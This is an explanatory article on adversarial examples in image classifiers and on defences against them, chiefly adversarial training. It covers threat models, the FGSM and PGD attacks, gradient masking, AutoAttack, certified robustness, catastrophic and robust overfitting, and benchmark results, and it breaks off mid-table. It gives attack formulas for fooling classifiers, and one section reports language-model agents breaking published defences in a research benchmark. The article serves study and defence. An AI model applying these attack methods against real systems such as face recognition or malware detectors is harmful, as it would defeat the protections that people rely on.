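# Adversarial training, normalisation, model compression and label smoothing as defences against adversarial examples

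## What are adversarial examples, and how is a defence against them tested?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker can add a pattern to a photograph's pixels, too faint for a person to notice, so that a neural network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy, often with high confidence. Text and audio models have the same weakness, but researchers have built most of the attacks, defences and shared benchmarks for image classifiers. The weakness matters wherever someone could benefit from the mistake, as with face recognition or malware detection.

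Four families of defence change the network itself rather than its inputs. Adversarial training trains the network on adversarial examples. Normalisation rescales the network's weights or the signals inside it. Compression removes weights or stores them with fewer bits. Label smoothing softens the training labels, for example by changing the target from "100% cat" to "91% cat, 1% for each of the nine other classes". Engineers mostly use the last three for other reasons (faster training, cheaper hardware, less overfitting), so any robustness would be an added benefit.

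It is hard to measure whether a defence improves robustness. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, though most had appeared to work in their creators' own tests.

### Threat models, norms and benchmarks

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. A threat model defines what the attacker knows and which changes the attacker may make. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole network, including its weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, or must build the attack on a different network and hope that it also works on the target (a transfer attack).

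*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition. If a network classifies an image x correctly, another valid image z is an adversarial example for x when the network puts z in a wrong class and the distance between x and z is at most ε. The number ε (epsilon) is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured.

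The size of a change is usually measured in one of two ways. The l-infinity norm is the largest amount by which any single value changes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so an l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value of every pixel by up to eight steps. The l2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the summed squares. An l2 budget lets the attacker make many tiny changes or a few big ones. On a small image, a budget of 0.5 allows a change of about two steps in every value, or of half the full brightness range in a single value. Both norms are rough approximations of whether a person would notice the change. For example, most people would not notice a slight rotation, even though it is a very large change in either norm.

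Most experiments use one of three datasets. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet has over a million full-size photographs in a thousand classes. MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, is much easier than the other two, and results on it often don't hold for them. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the customary budgets: 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 and 3.0 for ImageNet. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks at such fixed budgets; *VanillaBench* (2026) analysed 186 of its entries across four threat models. The leaderboard's main figure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the images have not been altered.

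### How an attacker finds the change

Random noise rarely fools a good classifier, so an attacker has to choose the direction in which to change the image. Training computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss. The direction comes from the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇L, which lists how steeply the loss rises with each pixel value.

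Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here y is the correct class. Each value in x changes by the full budget, increasing where the slope of the loss is positive and decreasing where it is negative. If the loss were linear around x, no other change within the l-infinity budget could raise it more. In one of their tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the images made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

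The loss is no flat ramp, so a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones and measures the slope again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

The loop goes as follows.

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget around x.
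2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by the step size α (alpha), usually a fraction of ε, in the direction of the sign.
4. Project back, the operation written Π: clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and any that has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps, then check whether the label has changed. If it has not, start again from another random point.

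For an l2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient instead of its sign, and the projection shortens the whole change to length ε.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture failed badly for many other researchers' networks, but it has held up fairly well for Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained on PGD examples. They reported 47.04% robust accuracy for it, and the stronger tests of Croce and Hein later lowered that to 44.04%.

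### The ratio a defence has to raise

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) gives a short calculation of the size of change an attacker needs. Let m be the logit gap, which is the correct class's logit minus a rival's. Let g be the gradient of m with respect to the image x, with one number per pixel value. If the network is roughly linear near x, adding a change δ to the image moves the gap from m to about m + δ·g.

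The attacker wants that sum below zero. With every entry of δ limited to ±ε, the best choice is δ = −ε · sign(g), because each pixel value then pushes the gap down as hard as it can. The products add up to −ε times the sum of the absolute values in g, which is the l1 norm of g, written ‖g‖₁. The label flips once ε‖g‖₁ exceeds m, so the smallest successful budget is about

ε* ≈ m / ‖g‖₁

or in words, the logit gap divided by the gradient gap. With several rival classes, the one with the smallest ratio decides.

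A worked example shows why imperceptible changes are enough. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. If the two gradients differ by 0.01 at each of them, ‖g‖₁ is 30.72, and a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) shifts the logit gap by 0.96. That is enough to misclassify an image whose correct class leads by 0.9, but a lead of 3 would require a budget near 25/255. If the signs of the changes were random, as in noise, most of the contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller.

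The estimate is fairly accurate when budgets are small. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Shafahi and colleagues predicted that 54.97% of images would survive a change of 8/255, and 56.22% survived an attack of that size. For an ordinary network they predicted 0% and measured 13.33%. The estimate is much less accurate on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, where they predicted 56.73% for the adversarially trained network and measured 95.25%, though they still call the prediction a good ballpark figure. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives another reason for caution, reporting that networks were less linear along FGSM directions than along random ones. The ratio is only a guide to what a defence must change.

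To make a network harder to fool at a given budget, a defence must raise m / ‖g‖₁. It can widen the logit gap, shrink the gradients, or align them so that a change that lowers the correct class's logit lowers its rivals' logits equally. Adversarial training targets the ratio most directly, by penalising the network when a change within the budget flips its classification of an image. Advocates of normalisation hope that controlling the scale of signals or weights will keep the gradients small. Advocates of compression hope that fewer or coarser weights will leave fewer ways for tiny changes to add up. Label smoothing deliberately narrows the logit gap, so it helps only if the gradient gap shrinks faster.

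Higher confidence alone does not make a network more robust. Multiplying every logit by ten also multiplies the numerator and denominator of the ratio by ten, so the same changes still fool the network. However, this scaling can stop the attack from finding those changes.

### Why a failed attack proves little

PGD usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. As that probability approaches 1, the gradient of the loss approaches zero, and ordinary computer arithmetic eventually rounds it to exactly zero, leaving the attack no slope to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. A refined PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions, restored the gradients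 and gave a much more accurate assessment. Their full set of attacks reduced accuracy to 40.22%. The network's original evaluation had reported a similar figure, 43.17%, but a test using only off-the-shelf PGD would have greatly overstated its robustness.

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The gradients can vanish, rounding steps can leave no usable slope, or randomness can make each gradient point in a different direction. The loss surface can also have so many small peaks that PGD gets stuck on one.

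Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found a case of this last kind in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They tested logit squeezing, a relative of label smoothing that penalises large logits during training, alongside adversarial training. They attacked each network using PGD with its default settings, then with more and larger steps, and then added many random restarts (10,000 on MNIST, 100 on CIFAR-10). The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10, the latter twice the usual figure.

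| Robust accuracy | Default PGD | More, larger steps | Plus many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

In the left-hand column for CIFAR-10, logit squeezing beats adversarial training by eleven points under default PGD, but the correct ranking is the reverse. Neither network is much use at that budget. PGD has also overestimated the robustness of some label-smoothed networks in much the same way.

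The table also shows the best-known symptom of a test that overstates robustness, which is that accuracy keeps dropping as the attacker adds steps or restarts. Another symptom is a weaker attacker outdoing a stronger one. An attacker with full access to the weights should do at least as well as one without it, and this held for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which had about 64% accuracy against transfer attacks and 46% against white-box ones. A 2020 defence tested by Croce and Hein showed the symptom. White-box PGD on the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 89.48%, but a black-box attack that used no gradients cut it to 35.82%, and a white-box attack with a better loss cut it to zero.

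Every attack gives an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy. A measured robust accuracy of 50% means that the attack fooled the network on half the images, and a stronger attack might fool it on more. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) says these evaluations are particularly sensitive to attack settings and implementation details, among other factors.

### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

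Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that people testing a defence don't have to choose the attack settings. It runs four attacks with fixed parameters and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found. One version maximises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that divides the difference between two logits by the spread among the top few, so rescaling the logits does not change it. This version targets each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong class, rather than working within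 a fixed limit. The last, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so it can reveal whether gradient masking has made the other three fail.

AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy below the originally reported figure for 48 of 49 published networks without random components. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight, and one MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

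Croce and Hein offered this fixed suite of attacks as a minimum test, and it is sensible to treat it as one, because it takes no account of how a particular defence works. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack around the defence, for instance by averaging the gradient over many runs of a randomised network, or by replacing a step that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), the evaluation checklist that Carlini and others published in 2019 includes using a diverse set of adaptive attacks and showing that they have converged.

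*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) collects several examples that support the checklist. Defences that use a diffusion model to clean an image before classification collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and drew enough random samples. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. One attack, designed for networks in which one part of the loss dominates another, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

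Scionis and colleagues object instead to testing at a single budget. They combine attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image, which yields robust accuracy at every budget. When they varied the l2 budget and re-ran AutoAttack, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. At the customary budgets, their ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out networks in l2, but on only five of 13 in l-infinity, where AutoAttack stayed ahead by 0.2 points on average. The l-infinity result is mildly reassuring for the many published results at 8/255. The ensemble does not help with gradient masking, because every attack in their pool relies on gradients.

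### AI agents as attackers

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason weak defences survive. Carlini and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could carry out these attacks unaided. They filtered 612,495 papers down to 211 distinct defences with public code and tried to run each one. Most would not run after a few hours' effort. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 tidy versions written as teaching exercises.

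The agent first gets the defended network to run, then makes it differentiable, attacks it with FGSM, and finally extends that attack to PGD. A defence counts as broken if robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in that round, 31 of the 51 defences ran and 22 became differentiable. FGSM succeeded against 13, and the full attack against 11. Much of the difficulty was therefore ordinary software engineering, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. But when a defence obscured its gradients, so that following them did not help the attack, the agent never found the fix, which is most of what an expert contributes.

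The later conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports better results. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real-world defences, and an ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. These figures are best read as a lower bound, since they come from 2025 models. The first round cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so researchers have little excuse for publishing a defence without letting an agent try to break it.

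### Certified robustness

These tests measure empirical robustness, meaning how well the network withstands the attacks people have tried. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the label. One way to get such a proof is to bound how fast the logit gap can change. The linear estimate uses only the slope at x, which may differ from the slope a little further off. But if the gap can nowhere change by more than K per unit of distance, where K is a Lipschitz constant, then any image whose gap exceeds Kε is safe. Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image, takes a vote, and derives an l2 guarantee from the margin of the vote.

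A certificate gives a lower bound on a network's accuracy under the best possible attack, and an actual attack gives an upper bound. The two are rarely close, though one MNIST network tested by Croce and Hein has a proven accuracy of 93.32% and scored 93.96% under AutoAttack. Mosbach and colleagues point out that the provable figure is usually too low to be useful unless the designers train the network specifically to raise it, and that this training may interfere with the defence under test. In 2020 certified methods still trailed adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets. A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it, and Talluri cites a benchmark that found bugs in three established verification programs.

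## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked versions of its training images, each with its correct label. Szegedy and others published their discovery of adversarial examples in 2013. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added FGSM images to training in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Networks trained this way resisted FGSM, but in 2016 Kurakin and others defeated them by taking several smaller FGSM steps instead of one. Mądry and colleagues then trained on a multi-step attack, PGD, and most researchers now mean this version when they say "adversarial training".

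### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss L over images x with labels y. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause by changing it:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, for instance every δ with no entry above 8/255 in absolute value. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed change while the weights are held fixed. The developer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep this loss low on average over the data (E stands for that average). Statisticians had studied problems of this form for decades, going back to Abraham Wald.

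If the inner maximum, the highest cross-entropy loss around an image, is under log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every allowed change, so no attack within S can change the predicted label. But nobody knows how to compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so developers run an attack and use the loss it reaches as an estimate. FGSM training fits the same formula but estimates the maximum more crudely, using a single step.

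### One training iteration

A typical CIFAR-10 setup has a budget of 8/255, ten PGD steps of 2/255 and batches of 128 images. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses these settings as its baseline. One iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw 128 images with their labels.
2. Attack each image with PGD, leaving the weights alone: start from a random point within 8/255 of the image and take ten steps of 2/255.
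3. Run the network on the finished images, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights once.
4. Discard the attacked images.

Ten attack steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by up to 20/255, which is more than the full allowed range of 16/255. The next time the same image comes up, the attack starts from a new random point and targets the updated weights, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times within a batch. Over 110 epochs (passes through the 50,000 training images), the baseline makes about 43,000 weight updates, with ten attack steps for each.

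Mądry and colleagues trained their own CIFAR-10 network against a seven-step attack. It classified 50.0% of test images correctly under that attack and 45.8% under a 20-step one. The small drop is a sign that the network had become harder to fool and had not merely adapted to seven-step attacks.

### Why train on the attacked image?

Step 3 treats the attacked images as ordinary data, although the attack depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, justifies this for smooth losses. If δ is the true maximiser, no allowed adjustment to δ can raise the loss, so a small change to the weights affects the highest loss only through its direct effect on the loss, not through any change in δ. A weight update that lowers the loss on the attacked image therefore also lowers the highest loss around the original image.

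Neither of the theorem's conditions holds exactly. Common network components, such as units that output zero for every negative input, put kinks in the loss, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems but pointed out that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training. This shows that the updates work against PGD. Their evidence that PGD gets close to the maximum was that many random starts end at similar losses.

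If the attack used in training doesn't find the maximum loss, training minimises an underestimate of it. Weight updates can lower this underestimate by making the network robust, or by changing the loss surface so that the attack fails while adversarial examples remain. In the second case, training has produced gradient masking. One-step attacks have often led to this problem, which multi-step PGD has mostly avoided.

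The network must also be large enough. To resist an l-infinity attack, it has to assign one label to a whole box of images around each training image, which takes a more complicated decision boundary than labelling single points. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks on PGD examples, the networks gave every image the same label, even though networks of that size could learn to classify unaltered images.

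### TRADES and the weight on robustness

The min-max objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced one by splitting the robust error into two parts. One part is the share of images that the network gets wrong without any attack. The other, the boundary error, is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each:

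L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and x′ is any image within the budget. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two lists of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The left-hand term rewards correct answers on clean images. The right-hand term ignores the label and penalises the network for changing its answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The number β sets the price of changing it. (Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for β.)

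The training loop is almost the same as before, but PGD now maximises the KL term. *SORA* (2026) gives ten steps and β = 6 as the usual CIFAR-10 settings. The KL term is at its minimum at x, where its gradient is zero, so Zhang and colleagues add a little random noise to x before starting the attack.

A toy example shows why there may be a trade-off. Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1 and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows every switch makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker with budget ε can always fool it. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. A very small β favours the switching classifier, while a very large β favours the constant one.

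Real images are kinder than this, but the pattern is similar. Zhang and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with different weights and attacked it with 20-step PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and reduces clean accuracy by about four. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only six more points of robust accuracy and reduces clean accuracy by another five. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the whole range, probably because the task is so easy. AutoAttack would lower the robust accuracy figures somewhat, but the direction of the trade-off is clear.

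### The cost, and one-step training

An ordinary training iteration needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack needs eleven of each, and Zhang and colleagues put the typical slowdown at more than tenfold. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network took about 80 hours to train.

FGSM training needs only two passes. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same 18-layer network (a ResNet-18) with each method in one codebase. Training took 1,996 seconds with FGSM and 6,954 with PGD. For years, however, FGSM training did not produce robust networks. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with large budgets overfitted to those examples and had no robustness to PGD. They called this label leaking, a term from Kurakin and others. FGSM computes its change from the correct label and always produces the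 same narrow kind of pattern, so a network can learn to use the pattern to infer the label. With small budgets, the loss is nearly linear, so FGSM and PGD produce similar examples and the problem mostly goes away.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revived one-step training with a very small change. They started the step from a random point within the budget instead of from the image itself. They tested the resulting CIFAR-10 networks with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

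| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The one-step runs took about 12 minutes each and the PGD run took 69. Wong and colleagues call their method as effective as PGD training, which is true compared with previously published PGD results, but their own PGD run, which used the same tricks to speed up training, was more than four points ahead. The two networks with zero robust accuracy performed well on clean images, and their training differed only slightly, in how the step began or how long it was, from that of networks with over 40% robust accuracy.

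### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through one-step training, the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the one-step attack, so a developer who tests only with FGSM won't notice the failure.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, report a clear case of catastrophic overfitting. At a budget of 8/255, their FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 84.89% clean accuracy but had 0.00% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. At 4/255, the same method did not collapse, and robust accuracy was 61.58%. The collapse can also happen on full-size photographs, as it did at 6/255 for an ImageNet network fine-tuned with FGSM, which ended with 0.08% accuracy under PGD.

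Pan and Yao's benchmark lists 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack for FGSM training at 8/255, rather than zero, because they tested the network as it was before the collapse. They attacked a held-out set of images throughout training and kept the version of the network that did best.

A random start does not solve the problem. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. In Mehouachi and Jabari's AutoAttack tests, random-start training scored 35.77% at 8/255 but zero at 12/255. In another set of their runs, it scored 0.00% at 8/255 under PGD, normally a weaker test than AutoAttack. The method seems to be close to its limit at the standard budget, where results can vary between runs.

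According to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), the random start helps because it shortens the change to the image. FGSM assumes that the loss is linear between the original image and the end of the step, which is more accurate over a shorter distance. With a step of ε from a uniformly random point, clipping leaves the change at the limit for about half the pixel values and between zero and the limit for the rest, so the change is about 18% shorter in the l2 norm. A step of 2ε pushes every value back to the limit, and Wong and colleagues' network collapsed at exactly that setting, which fits this explanation well. The explanation may also account for why the random start fails at larger budgets, where even the shortened step is too long.

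*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes instead that the random start helps the network recover after a collapse has begun. In one experiment, the researchers removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever they detected a collapse. The network collapsed and recovered several times and stayed robust, whereas ordinary random-start training collapsed after about 15,000 batches. A random start is therefore not essential, although it may also prevent some collapses.

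Mehouachi and Jabari instead suggest that the collapse is linked to gradients concentrated in a few pixel values. FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount, however small its gradient. It moves exactly along the gradient if the gradient is spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, but if 31 values carry nearly all of it, the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). They found that gradients became sharply more concentrated just as the collapse began, though the timing alone does not show that concentration causes the collapse. Their remedy adapts the norm of the attack to each image, so that pixels with small gradients change less when the gradient is concentrated. It raised AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 from zero to 42.43%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, their method still collapsed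 late in training with the setting they had chosen on CIFAR-10.

### Weight drift and a guard against it

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) offers a more recent explanation based on the weights. Pan retrained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM and, every 100 batches, saved both the current weights and a running average over roughly the last 2,000 batches. The collapse came at epochs 19 to 21 in three runs. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The FGSM and PGD steps, which had pointed in similar directions (a cosine of 0.82), became unrelated (0.00). The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout.

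Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their averaged values to their current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack along the way. After a collapse, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy along this path, but the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. The weights had drifted in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so gradient descent on that loss did almost nothing to bring them back. By the end, robust accuracy measured with a three-step PGD attack had risen to 86%, even though the ten-step attack broke the network. This is gradient masking, which short attacks can fail to detect.

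The remedy is a guard that measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch, and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy is more than eight points below its best so far. Healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points, and every collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6. A delay of one epoch can be critical. In one run, an eight-point threshold led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. With a ten-point threshold, the guard reset the weights one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

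With the guard, Pan's CIFAR-10 networks averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, and none of the four runs collapsed. The best earlier one-step method in Pan and Yao's benchmark scored 50.10%, and PGD training with averaged weights scored 50.49% with about twice the computation. Pan's result is partly due to the underlying training method, which adds loss terms that keep the logits for clean and attacked images close together. Without the guard, two of four runs collapsed and the other two averaged 50.67%, so the guard helped by preventing collapses. It fired in only one of the four guarded runs. In a separate test, resetting the weights at a fixed epoch rescued that run almost as well, which suggests that the benefit comes from the reset itself.

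None of the four guarded runs collapsed, but by Pan's own calculation, that result is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The guard also cannot rescue plain FGSM training, because there the average eventually drifts along with the weights. Pan measured the drift in plain FGSM training, but the guard works only on a different method, so its success is limited evidence for the theory. In one unguarded run, accuracy collapsed on the test images but stayed high on the held-out images, so a check on held-out images would have missed the collapse.

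### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Training on multi-step attacks has a slower problem. In ordinary training, running for longer rarely hurts accuracy on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training it usually does. They called this robust overfitting. When they repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8%, soon after the scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) at epoch 100. By epoch 200 it had fallen to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images had kept improving. The same happened on other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs:

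| Dataset and l-infinity budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this loss of robustness on new images is gradual. Testing with PGD reveals it. Rice and colleagues could not fully explain it. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline smoother but did not prevent it, and their best results were worse. Wider networks were more robust, but they also lost robustness after the peak.

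The best remedy they found was early stopping, in which the developer sets aside some training images, attacks them with PGD after each epoch and keeps the weights that classify them most accurately. On a ResNet-18, 1,000 such images were enough to pick weights with 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best weights from any point in training. Standard remedies for ordinary overfitting did worse by the end of training. For example, masking out random patches of the training images gave 51.2%, and penalising large weights gave 44.8%. Only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, gave a clear further gain, to 59.8%. Later researchers have also tried softer labels.

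Early stopping also changed the comparison between TRADES and PGD training. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.61% for TRADES, against 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Pang and colleagues point out that the TRADES code cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped training one epoch later, close to the peak, whereas Mądry and colleagues had not stopped early. When Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training early, using the same architecture and test attack, it reached 57.7%, about a percentage point above the published TRADES result. Most of TRADES's apparent lead therefore came from when training stopped, though the method still gives developers a useful control over the trade-off.

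Averaging the weights during training also improves robustness. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised the accuracy of PGD training under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49%. They conclude that good one-step methods can match or beat PGD training. On CIFAR-10, this is true of PGD training without weight averaging, but none of their one-step methods beat PGD training with it.

### How much do ordinary settings matter?

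Other routine training choices might also matter, since the stopping point can account for nearly ten points. Pang and colleagues compared the settings used by 21 published CIFAR-10 methods and found little consistency. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images, and weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0005.

They then changed one setting at a time while keeping the training method fixed. A slightly different weight decay alone could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. Of the common values, 0.0005 worked best, and networks trained with smaller values learned faster but overfitted sooner. Replacing the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, with Adam cut AutoAttack accuracy from 48.51% to 44.04%. Quadrupling the batch size lowered a larger network's accuracy under PGD by more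 than six points, but raising the learning rate in proportion reversed most of the drop. Some choices hardly mattered, such as increasing the learning rate or the budget gradually at the start of training.

Many papers on adversarial training claim improvements of only a point or two. If the new method and its baseline also differ in weight decay or schedule, such a gain is not good evidence that the method works. Poor settings can also hide a real improvement. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with better settings, it set a new record on the AutoAttack leaderboard of the time, so the early-stopping result does not show that TRADES adds nothing. Their experiments cover only CIFAR-10, and the best settings may differ on other datasets.

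Even careful baselines can produce different scores. A ResNet-18 trained with Pang and colleagues' standard PGD recipe scored 48.51% under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao's PGD baseline without weight averaging scored 44.33%, although it used the same architecture, budget, batch size and weight decay, and was also the version that did best on held-out images. One difference is that Pan and Yao changed the learning rate smoothly, while Pang and colleagues cut it in sudden steps, which Rice and colleagues had found to work better. A new method that scored 47% would look clearly better than Pan and Yao's baseline but worse than Pang and colleagues'.

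## How robust are adversarially trained networks, and what does the robustness cost?

The best adversarially trained networks correctly classify about three quarters of CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44% on the same test, and an ordinary network scores zero. Adversarial training clearly works, but the best ordinary networks classify almost all CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack, so a large gap remains.

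A WideResNet, a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, ranks first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard with 73.71% robust accuracy. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Two papers report better results outside the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, beat the WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy, compared with 62.12% for the top ImageNet entry in *VanillaBench*, which draws on RobustBench.

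| Dataset and l-infinity budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Transformer, Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
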